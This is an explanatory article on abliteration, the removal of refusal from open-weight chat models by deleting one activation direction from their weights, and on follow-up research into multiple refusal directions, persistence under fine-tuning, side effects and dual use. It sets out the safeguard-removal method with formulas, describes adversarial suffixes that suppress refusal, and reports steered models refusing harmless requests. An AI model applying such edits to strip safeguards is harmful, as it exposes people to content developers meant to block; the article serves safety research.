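# Removing refusal by editing one direction out of a model's weights, as a precedent for removing misaligned dispositions

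## Directions, weight edits and what it means for an edit to persist

Abliteration is a way to stop a chat model from refusing requests by changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. It is based on an experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which removed refusal from thirteen chat models by deleting one direction from each model's internal activity. People who run and modify open-weight models, which anyone can download, coined the name and have since repeated the edit on many such models.

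Refusing harmful requests is a disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and developers train it in on purpose. Training can also produce dispositions that developers did not intend, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive users. A developer who traced one of these to an internal direction might try to delete that direction with a post-hoc edit, which changes the weights after training has produced the unwanted behaviour. Refusal is the best-tested case of such a deletion, so it is the obvious place to look for what to expect. The results need careful reading, because researchers mean several different things when they call an edit "persistent".

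### The residual stream

A language model produces text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The model first turns the token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any point it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It may be a few hundred numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one.

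The values in the stream are activations, which differ with every prompt, while the weights stay the same until someone trains or edits the model. The only weights that write to the stream are the embedding matrices and, in each layer, the output matrices of attention (which moves information between tokens) and the MLP (which processes each token separately). Whatever these matrices add remains available to later layers unless one of those layers cancels it.

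A single entry in the list need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors of length one in the residual stream. To measure how far an activation extends in a direction, they multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products.

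### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept can correspond to a direction is older than chat models. In 2013, researchers working on word embeddings noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", which suggested that a single direction represented gender. The usual way to find a concept's direction in a chat model is to run the model on prompts that involve the concept and on prompts that do not, average the activations in each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one.

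*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every concept as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models, for instance, represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is safe from such counterexamples, but it gives little reason to expect a direction for any particular concept. Finding a direction for sentiment is no evidence that there is one for deceit.

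Whether a researcher finds a direction can also depend on how they define the concept. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple linear detectors identified black and white stones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the detectors were trained to distinguish the current player's stones from the opponent's instead. A developer could likewise fail to find the direction behind some misbehaviour by looking for the wrong concept.

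### Fine-tuning, steering and editing

Developers turn a raw text predictor into a chat model by fine-tuning, which is further training on more specific material. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with example answers. Preference optimisation usually comes next. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and training shifts the model towards the preferred kind, either directly from the pairs or through a second model trained to predict the preferences.

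Both can alter every weight in the model, which takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, which needs fewer. It freezes each original matrix W and trains two small matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. This cut the number of trainable values for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. Developers can merge BA into W after training.

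Steering involves no training. Software intercepts the residual stream while the model runs and changes it before the next layer reads it, most simply by adding a vector. A second form, directional ablation, sets the component of every activation along a direction to zero. If h is the activation and d the direction, the replacement is

h′ = h − d(dᵀh),

where dᵀh is the measurement of h along d. Take a toy stream of two numbers, with h = (5, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The activation measures 3 along the direction. Subtracting three times d, which is (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4), and that measures zero.

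Weight orthogonalization achieves the same thing by changing the stored weights once. Suppose a layer has computed some internal vector z and is about to add Wz to the stream. Replace W by

W′ = W − ddᵀW,

and the layer adds Wz − d(dᵀWz) instead, which is its old contribution with the part along d already taken out. Do this to every matrix that writes to the stream, and to any constant terms the layers add, and the stream never contains anything along d, since it is only the sum of those contributions. Arditi and colleagues show that the two procedures are equivalent, so a test of one is a test of the other. The trick depends on ablation being linear in the activation. Adding a fixed vector is a different operation and, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, does not fold into the weight matrices in this way.

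### Five things "persists" can mean

**The edit needs no intervention at run time.** Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, call steering transient and weight edits persistent in this sense. A steered model is an ordinary model plus a piece of software, so anyone who copies only the weights gets the ordinary model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an experiment that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving alone everything the layers in between had computed. In all fourteen cases, across a Qwen and a Llama model, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. Editing the weights avoids this dependence on an added vector. It also suits the software that serves models, which generally expects a fixed sequence of computations, according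 to Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Steer2Edit*. Weight orthogonalization needs no run-time intervention by construction, so no experiment is needed to establish that it persists in this sense.

An edit has **weight persistence** if it stays in the weights under further training. Orthogonalization doesn't guarantee this, because it sets the component along d to zero only once, and later fine-tuning can put some of it back. If that fine-tuning uses a low-rank adapter, the edited matrix W′ is frozen and keeps the edit exactly, but the model now runs on W′ + BA, and the adapter's update BA can write along d. Weight persistence therefore has to be checked on the sum. The check takes only arithmetic on the weights before and after training, with no prompts.

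**The behaviour stays gone under further training.** This is behavioural persistence, and one can only check it by running the model and looking at what it does. It does not follow from weight persistence, because the behaviour could return by another route while the edit stays intact. For example, a council might put bollards across a lane that lorries use as a short cut through a village. A year later the bollards are still there, but the lorries are coming through on the road past the school. Someone would have to count the lorries to find that the measure had failed.

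Something similar can happen in a model, because a direction is one way a behaviour can arise and training can create others. Glass and colleagues call the two properties mechanistic persistence and behavioural preservation. They found that refusal can return to an edited model while the edit remains almost unchanged. Conversely, later training might overwrite the edit without bringing the behaviour back, if nothing in the new data rewarded that behaviour.

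**The behaviour stays gone under triggers or deliberate re-elicitation.** This kind of persistence can fail without any further training. Some behaviours appear only in response to a particular phrase or situation, so a model can pass every ordinary test because the testers did not think of the right prompt. Someone may also try to bring the behaviour back deliberately, by writing prompts to elicit it or by changing the model's activations directly. This is a stricter form of behavioural persistence, and arguably the one that matters most for a misaligned disposition, since a disposition is a tendency across many situations and any test covers only a few of them. Attempts to edit out emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, have faced this problem. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona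 Subspace*, distinguishes suppressing a disposition from removing it, and reports that three post-hoc edits left the disposition in place.

**The method keeps working on new models.** The first four senses concern one edited model, while this one concerns the technique. Edits could last in every model where the technique has worked, and it could still fail on next year's models. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence about it. Language models get replaced, and a direction found in one may not carry over to another with different data or a different architecture. Arditi and colleagues warn that their own result may not hold for larger models, proprietary models or models not yet built. Developers can also train new models to resist the edit.

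A developer who ships a single model and never trains it again could do without weight persistence but would care a good deal about triggers. A developer who releases open weights has to expect other people to fine-tune them, so behavioural persistence under training matters much more. Evidence that is sufficient for the first developer may therefore give the second no assurance.

### Narrowness and dual use

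An edit is narrow if only the target behaviour changes. Deleting even one direction out of thousands can change other behaviours, because a model appears to represent many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) summarises, the model does this by giving concepts overlapping directions. Removing one direction therefore removes part of any direction that overlaps with it. Even a direction that overlapped with no others might serve several behaviours, and deleting it would change all of them.

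Standard benchmarks can miss an edit's effects on other traits. Perin and colleagues edited a Llama 3.1 model to reduce hallucination (making things up), then measured other traits with prompts meant to bring each one out. The model's score for "evil" fell from 95 to 26, and its score for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, fell from 92 to 51. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed. Both side effects are welcome, but an edit aimed at one trait changed at least three, and a developer who checked only MMLU would not have known. Their method adds a small correction to the weights rather than orthogonalizing them, but the problem is general. Tests of whether an edit is narrow therefore have to cover other dispositions as well as general ability.

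The other property is dual use, meaning that the same edit can remove safe tendencies or unsafe ones. Removing the refusal direction makes a model help with requests it ought to decline, but removing a direction for deceit, if someone finds one, would make it safer. Changing the minus sign in the orthogonalization formula to a plus strengthens the component along the direction, so a method for finding the direction behind a bad disposition also provides much of what is needed to make that disposition worse. When Perin and colleagues subtracted their "evil" correction from Llama 3.1, the trait fell close to zero even under prompts written to elicit it. Adding the same correction raised it from zero to 63 under ordinary questions. They consider the dual-use risk greater for edits to weights than for steering.

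Editing a direction requires access to the weights. If a company keeps them private, only its staff or someone who has stolen a copy can delete or strengthen a direction. If the company releases them, it can remove a bad disposition beforehand, but anyone who downloads the model can apply the same operation to whatever the company chose to leave in.

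## The 2024 experiment that removed refusal from thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues originally set out to find the circuit behind refusal, not to remove it. A circuit here means the particular attention heads and neurons that together make a chat model decline a request. They used the standard method, which is to copy activations from one run of a model into another and see which components change the answer, but it gave them only a rough outline of a circuit and not much understanding. According to their April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they then switched from studying components to looking for a feature of the residual stream as a whole. The project's supervisor later called this a fallback idea.

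The experiment tested the hypothesis that different harmful requests all produce the same internal feature, and that once this feature is in the residual stream, the model writes as if it should refuse. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests. Both predictions are about the effects of intervening in the model, so a correlation between the feature and refusal would not be enough to confirm them.

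Arditi and colleagues tested thirteen open-weight chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). Some developers had used preference optimisation to train in refusal and others only supervised fine-tuning, so the result does not depend on one style of training. The finished paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference, and its results are about the models of that time. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares more recent releases with their predecessors and finds that more refusal survives in the newer model in some pairs and less in others, by varying amounts.

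### Finding the direction

The researchers took the usual difference of averages, here between harmful and harmless instructions:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless),  r̂ = r / ‖r‖.

Here μ is an average activation and ‖r‖ is the length of r. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic or wording, and leaves what the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack.

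This yields a different candidate at each layer. The researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions. They ran the reported tests on fresh instructions, because reusing the ones that had guided their choice would have been circular. For the preview, they chose each direction only by how well removing it suppressed refusal, so they had not selected for its ability to cause refusal when added.

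They also plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which points are most spread out. The harmful and harmless requests separated along this first axis alone, and after a certain layer it coincided with the difference of means. The preview calls this strong evidence that refusal occupies one dimension. That seems overstated, since two groups of prompts chosen to differ will usually separate along some axis. The separation also does not show that the model uses that axis, so the interventions are better evidence.

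### Erasing the direction and adding it

To test erasure, the researchers applied directional ablation at every layer and every token while the models answered 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, from malware to breaches of privacy. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". They also used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to check each answer. The phrase count alone could mislead, because a model that produced gibberish would use no stock phrases and would seem to have complied. The models refused nearly every instruction without ablation, but with it they rarely refused and many of their answers were unsafe.

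In the reverse test, the researchers measured the average component of the activations along r̂ on harmful requests, then set that component to the same value on harmless requests. The models began to refuse the harmless requests. Gemma 7B refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification matters in education, it answered that gamification was inappropriate there and could be addictive. The second answer is closer to a disapproving lecture than to a refusal, which may hint that the direction represents something broader than an instruction to decline.

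The researchers added the direction at a single layer, and the residual stream carried it onward. They erased it at every layer because, if they had erased it at only one, later layers could have written it again.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation on other chat models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. Removing the estimated direction reduced the models' refusal rates on harmful requests from 92–99 per cent to 2–6 per cent. As a control, they ablated a random direction, which changed nothing. This suggests that the drop in refusals was not simply the result of deleting a direction throughout the model.

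Researchers were adding directions to models before 2024, although the supervisor reports often meeting people who think this paper introduced the idea. The preview credits several earlier groups. In 2023, Zou and colleagues extracted a "harmfulness" direction from Vicuna 13B, and adding it raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues steered a model's refusals on multiple-choice questions, but found that the same steering did not bypass refusal in open-ended answers. Arditi and colleagues' contribution was to remove refusal reliably in open-ended answers and across many models.

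Further support came from an adversarial suffix, a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker appends to a harmful request to make a model comply. Arditi and colleagues examined one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B and found that it worked by stopping the refusal direction from building up in the stream. The suffix had been found by trial and error, without the direction in mind, but it weakened the same signal the researchers were deleting. They examined only one suffix, on the smallest of the thirteen models, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

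### The edit to the weights

The researchers also made the change by weight orthogonalization, replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW.

In the formula, r̂ᵀW is a row of numbers, one for each column of W, measuring how far that column extends along r̂. Multiplying by r̂ turns each number into a vector along r̂, and the subtraction removes that vector from the column. What a layer writes is a weighted sum of these columns, so if no column has a component along r̂, the sum has none either, whatever the prompt.

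Suppose r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix has columns (2, 1) and (−4, 3). The component of (2, 1) along r̂ is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2r̂ = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The column (−4, 3) is already at right angles to r̂, since 0.6 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = 0, so the edit leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the layer adds its two columns together. The original matrix writes (−2, 4), which has a component of 2 along r̂, and run-time ablation would change it to (−3.2, 2.4). The edited matrix writes the same vector, since (0.8, −0.6) + (−4, 3) = (−3.2, 2.4).

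That covers a single write, but a model makes many, and each depends on the ones before it. We can show that the match holds throughout by comparing two copies of the model on the same prompt. One has its original weights, and software ablates r̂ after every write. The other has edited weights and no such software. Let P be the operation that removes the component along r̂, so that Ph = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) and W′ = PW.

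Both copies start with the same stream, because ablating a token's original embedding gives the same vector as looking the token up in the edited embedding matrix. Suppose that at some later point both streams hold the same vector h, with nothing along r̂. The edit doesn't change the matrices that read from the stream, so the next component computes the same internal vector z from h in both copies. In the ablated copy the stream becomes P(h + Wz). Since P is linear, this equals Ph + PWz, and Ph is h because h has nothing along r̂. In the edited copy the stream becomes h + W′z, which is the same vector because W′ = PW. The same reasoning applies to every later write, so the two copies give the same output for every prompt.

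The proof assumes that each matrix's output goes straight into the stream, and that the edit also projects r̂ out of any constants the layers add. It holds for any number of matrices. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies the formula to GPT-OSS-20B, a "mixture of experts" model whose layers each contain many alternative sub-networks. It edits every sub-network's matrix with the same direction. The paper treats the two forms of ablation as interchangeable in effect but different as threats, because only the weight edit is saved in the model's files.

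The edit stops layers from writing along r̂, but the parts of later layers that respond to r̂ keep their original weights. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that refusal returned when Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction and then added the difference of means back in. The model no longer produced the signal to refuse, but it could still act on that signal when someone supplied it. If a developer used the same operation on a misaligned disposition, the weights that respond to its signal would presumably remain too.

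### Why the edited weights cannot restore themselves

Nobody can reverse the projection from the edited weights alone. In the example, the edit turned the column (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), but it would have done the same to (1.4, 0.2) or any other vector of the form (0.8, −0.6) + t r̂, where t is any number. Applying the formula again changes nothing, even with its sign reversed, because the term to be subtracted or added, r̂r̂ᵀW′, is now zero.

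The edit removes very little information. It discards one number for each column, and in Llama 3 8B, whose residual stream is 4,096 numbers long, that is one number in every 4,096 of the edited matrices. Someone could compute r̂ from the edited weights, since it is the one direction along which none of the edited columns has a component, but they could not compute how strongly each column had pointed along it before the edit.

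All this matters only if the original weights are unavailable. For the thirteen models in the experiment, they were free to download, so anyone could get the refusing version. A company that edited a bad disposition out of a model before release would be in a better position, provided that it never published or leaked the earlier checkpoint. If both versions got out, anyone with the two files would have the old behaviour and could also recover the direction behind it, because subtracting the edited weights from the original ones gives r̂r̂ᵀW, in which every column is a multiple of r̂.

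### How often the edited models complied

Arditi and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on a model's safeguards, to compare the edit with other attacks. It measures the share of harmful requests that a model fulfills. HarmBench's rules call for each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, but the researchers also ran the edited models without one.

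The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2 per cent of the requests with its system prompt and 74.8 per cent without it. The system prompt made a much larger difference to Llama 2 7B, which complied with 22.6 per cent with it and 79.9 per cent without it. The larger Llama 2 models followed the same pattern. On the Qwen models, a single edit that covered all requests did about as well as attacks that search for a new adversarial suffix for each request.

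The system prompts probably explain the gap. Qwen's default prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, while Llama 2's much longer prompt told it to be safe and to avoid harmful or unethical content. An edited model can still follow instructions, including an instruction to decline. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that system prompts move a model's activations along a different direction from the one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and that this movement influences refusal more directly. Deleting r̂ would leave that influence largely intact.

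The Llama 2 result shows that a removed behaviour can return under a trigger. Refusal often came back when the model was given the developer's default system prompt, a paragraph of plain English that nobody had to search for. If the researchers had tested Llama 2 only without that prompt, the edit would have looked far more complete than it was.

Even in the best of these conditions, the edited models failed to produce the harmful content for about a fifth of the requests. HarmBench counts a response as successful only if it delivers the harmful content, so these failures include vague or wrong answers as well as refusals.

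### What happened to everything else

Arditi and colleagues gave the models the same tests before and after the edit, to check that it had not stopped refusals by making the models less capable. On MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), the edited models scored almost exactly the same as the originals. But some of Qwen 7B's and Yi 34B's scores changed by more than statistical uncertainty would readily explain. For the other eleven models, the changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

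TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular falsehoods such as superstitions and conspiracy theories and measures whether a model avoids them, was the test that showed a consistent loss. Accuracy fell on all thirteen models, by as much as 5.9 percentage points, and by between 1.0 and 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Any one drop might be chance, but if each score had been as likely to rise as to fall, all thirteen would have fallen together only about once in 8,000 tries. The models within a family resemble one another, so the true odds are less extreme, but the edit almost certainly had some effect on this test.

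The researchers suggest that TruthfulQA covers subjects close to those that models refuse, because its questions deal with misinformation and stereotypes. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may also be less likely to reject dubious claims. They note that earlier work found a similar drop in scores after fine-tuning removed a model's safeguards, which suggests that the loss of refusal caused the drop, rather than the projection itself. Either way, the edit affected more than refusal. These tests do not measure other dispositions, such as flattery or deceit, which later studies have examined.

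### The comparison with fine-tuning

Researchers already knew how to remove refusal by fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance. To compare this with ablation, Arditi and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter for Llama 3 8B on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The fine-tuned and ablated models both refused almost nothing, and neither had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

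So the edit did not achieve anything that training could not, as the researchers also said in defence of publishing it. Fine-tuning needs a collection of harmful answers and a training run that adjusts the weights step by step. The edit needs only requests and some matrix arithmetic, because it is based on how the model's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests before the model starts to answer. The edit is also far easier to describe afterwards. Someone who fine-tunes a model knows what data went in but usually not what changed inside, whereas the edit simply subtracts r̂r̂ᵀW from each weight matrix W it changes.

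A developer trying to remove a misaligned disposition might be able to use this kind of edit instead of writing thousands of examples of good behaviour. But the comparison covers only one model and one behaviour, which a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning also removes. It doesn't show whether an edit could remove something that fine-tuning cannot.

### What the researchers left open

Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof, meaning that it shows a refusal direction exists in each model they tried, not that they found the best way to extract it. Their method relies on several rules of thumb, and a better method might find a cleaner direction with fewer side effects. They used several measures of a model's coherence because they consider each one flawed. They make no claim about larger or future models.

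"Refusal direction" is a label of convenience, and the preview says that the direction might equally represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no human name. The experiments cannot tell these apart. A model that no longer represented a request as dangerous would have no reason to refuse it, so deleting a "danger" direction would stop refusals just as deleting a "refuse" direction would. The difference matters for other uses of the technique, because removing a model's representation of danger could affect many situations in which refusal never comes up. There may also be more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

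Another limit is that ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero, which may not be a normal value for the model. If harmless requests typically measure 10 along r̂ and harmful ones 18, setting both to zero gives every request a value that the model seldom produces, rather than making the harmful ones look harmless. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* raises this objection and gives the example of Hermes Eagle, a model built on the RWKV architecture instead of the transformer, which produced nonsense under ablation. The thirteen transformers still worked with the component set to zero, but nothing in the method guaranteed that they would.

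Arditi and colleagues also did not train any of their edited models further. Their results show that the edit suppresses refusal without intervention at run time, but not whether the edit or its effect on refusal would survive fine-tuning. When Glass and colleagues studied this question in 2026, they knew of no earlier study of it.

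## Whether refusal is a single direction

The title of the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* can be read as claiming either that one direction is enough to switch refusal off or on, or that this direction is all there is to refusal inside the model. Arditi and colleagues tested only the first claim. Later researchers have mostly confirmed it, but they have also found a good deal of refusal that the direction does not account for.

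### Directions found by training

The 2024 experiment computed its direction from average activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for one by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train neural networks. They started from a random vector and adjusted it while keeping the model's weights fixed. They optimised the vector to suppress refusal when ablated and cause it when added, as the original direction had. They also optimised it so that ablation would leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

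The difference of means has no counterpart to that last condition, and including it helped. On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the trained directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference of means did, and the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 40 per cent smaller on average. Ablating the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 61.1 to 52.8 per cent, while ablating the trained direction lowered it only to 56.7. Some of the TruthfulQA loss in the 2024 experiment therefore probably came from an imprecise direction rather than from the loss of refusal itself.

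Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They trained several perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ together, so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

would also work as a refusal direction. They call such a region a concept cone. With two vectors it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The λs cannot be negative because adding the reverse of a refusal direction would make the model refuse less.

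They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it at random and ablated each one separately. The weakest of these directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and the decline began at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. A cone contains infinitely many directions, so on this evidence refusal has no unique direction, although ablating any one of many is enough to remove it.

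### Why perpendicular directions can interfere

Ablating b₁ stops refusal even though b₂, which is perpendicular to b₁, also controls refusal. Removing b₁ doesn't immediately change the stream's component along b₂, but a later layer may read one direction and write along the other, so the ablation may change that component in later layers.

Ablating one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers. For example, if a stream holds two numbers, (3, 1), and a later layer adds the first to the second, the result is (3, 4). If we ablate the first direction, the stream becomes (0, 1), so the layer adds nothing and the second number stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this effect in real models when they trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

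They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer. In symbols, directions u and v are independent if

cos(x, u) = cos(x′, u) and cos(y, v) = cos(x, v) at every layer,

where x is the normal activation, x′ the activation with v ablated, and y the activation with u ablated. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite.

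The researchers added a penalty for failing this test and found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. Each was less effective than the difference of means, but their effects added up. On Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more together suppressed refusal better than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers was no better than ablating one, presumably because they were versions of the same direction.

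Gradient descent can find directions that work when someone intervenes on them but that the model seldom uses. To test for this, Wollschläger and colleagues trained adversarial suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes succeeded, so text alone can change the model's activity along that direction. However, they trained all their directions on the same target answers, which they had produced by intervening on the difference of means. This may have limited how different the directions could be.

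### Different kinds of refusal

Chat models refuse some requests for reasons other than harm, such as being unable to listen to a recording, having no body, or being asked a question that is missing something. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven categories of refusal on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concerned safety or content policy, four concerned requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities, and one consisted of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake.

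Each category's direction is the difference between the mean activations on prompts that call for that kind of refusal and on benign prompts. On Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it ranged from −0.06 between incomplete requests and mistaken refusals to 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes. Chance differences between prompts do not explain why the directions differ, since directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

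When the researchers steered strongly along each direction, however, the effect was almost the same, and the models refused nearly everything. This is weak evidence that the directions are similar, because differences between them can't show when a model refuses everything. The results at lower strengths are more informative. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99 per cent of harmful requests and 38 to 82 per cent of benign ones, depending on the direction. The test included many benign requests that Gemma was prone to refuse. The direction for professional advice produced the 82 per cent figure, but at a third of that strength it made Gemma refuse 94 per cent of harmful requests and only 29 per cent of benign ones. So the directions seem to differ mainly in how strongly they must be applied, and they all offer much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing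 benign ones.

The wording of the refusals differed more. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all its refusals of harmful requests cited its limits as an AI. When they steered it along the direction for incomplete requests, 76 per cent of its refusals cited a lack of clarity. The pattern was weaker in Llama.

Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they listed the thousand features in a layer that best distinguished refused harmful prompts from answered benign ones. In each of the three Gemma layers they examined, any two lists shared at least 731 features. The eleven directions may therefore be different mixtures of largely the same features.

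Ablation separated the categories more clearly than steering did. Removing a safety direction from Gemma ended its refusals of hate speech and of help with crimes, but 34 to 45 per cent of refusals remained in the four categories unrelated to safety. The best single direction, computed from a broad mix of prompts, stopped 97 per cent of the safety and content-policy refusals in the test and 41 per cent of the others.

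They also found that a deletion can fail because the direction was poorly estimated. On Gemma, they computed two directions from the same safety dataset, using different rules to choose the prompts. Ablating one stopped about 2 per cent of refusals, and ablating the other stopped 76 per cent. If a developer deletes a supposed direction for deceit and nothing changes, the estimate may have been poor, and a better one might still work.

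### How many directions control takes

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Adding directions should strengthen control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and counted an intervention as successful only if the model's answers remained coherent.

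Wang and colleagues measured how few directions are enough, and found that one was enough for refusals of harmful requests. Different extraction methods also gave different directions that worked about equally well, which fits with the concept cones. This result does not conflict with that of Wollschläger and colleagues, who asked how many different directions would work.

Refusals that the models had been instructed to give were harder to suppress. Wang and colleagues told the models to decline every request, then tried to suppress the refusals with up to five directions computed from refusing and compliant answers to harmless questions. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's answers became incoherent before ablation gave reliable control. The safety direction also had little effect on these refusals.

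This may help explain why Llama 2's default system prompt restored refusal in the 2024 experiment. But when Wang and colleagues told their two models to decline only harmful requests, ablating the single safety direction still suppressed refusal. Evidently some instructions, but not all, can trigger refusal by a route that the edit does not block. Both models are small, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

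Removing extra directions as a precaution can also remove wanted effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes an attempt to stop steering for other traits, such as power-seeking, from weakening a model's safeguards. The researchers removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction. Removing one dimension was enough in most cases, and removing more also removed some of the intended steering effect.

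### Recognising harm and refusing

The 2024 experiment left open whether its direction represents "refuse" or something like "danger". Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent the two separately. Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark where the model's answer should begin. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last added token.

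Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused made it possible to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. In these cases, activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while activations at the end of the whole prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The difference of means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1.

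Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish them. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The refusal direction seems to have made words of refusal more likely even when using them meant denying that a bomb is harmful.

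A reader of the researchers' blog post summarising the work, also called *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by triggering refusal words, and that it was unclear whether models represent declining as such. The objection does not apply to the result for the harmfulness direction, because adding that direction produced the opposite of a refusal word.

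If a model's refusal is separate from its recognition of harm, removing refusal could leave that recognition intact. The most direct test is in Reblitz-Richardson (2026), *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B lowered its refusal rate from 25 per cent to zero, but its score on moral judgements only from 0.75 to 0.73. A simple classifier could still identify moral content from the model's activations with perfect accuracy, though it had also done so at every stage of training, so this test may be too easy to reveal partial damage. The judgement score is better evidence, but it comes from one model that refused only a quarter of the requests before ablation.

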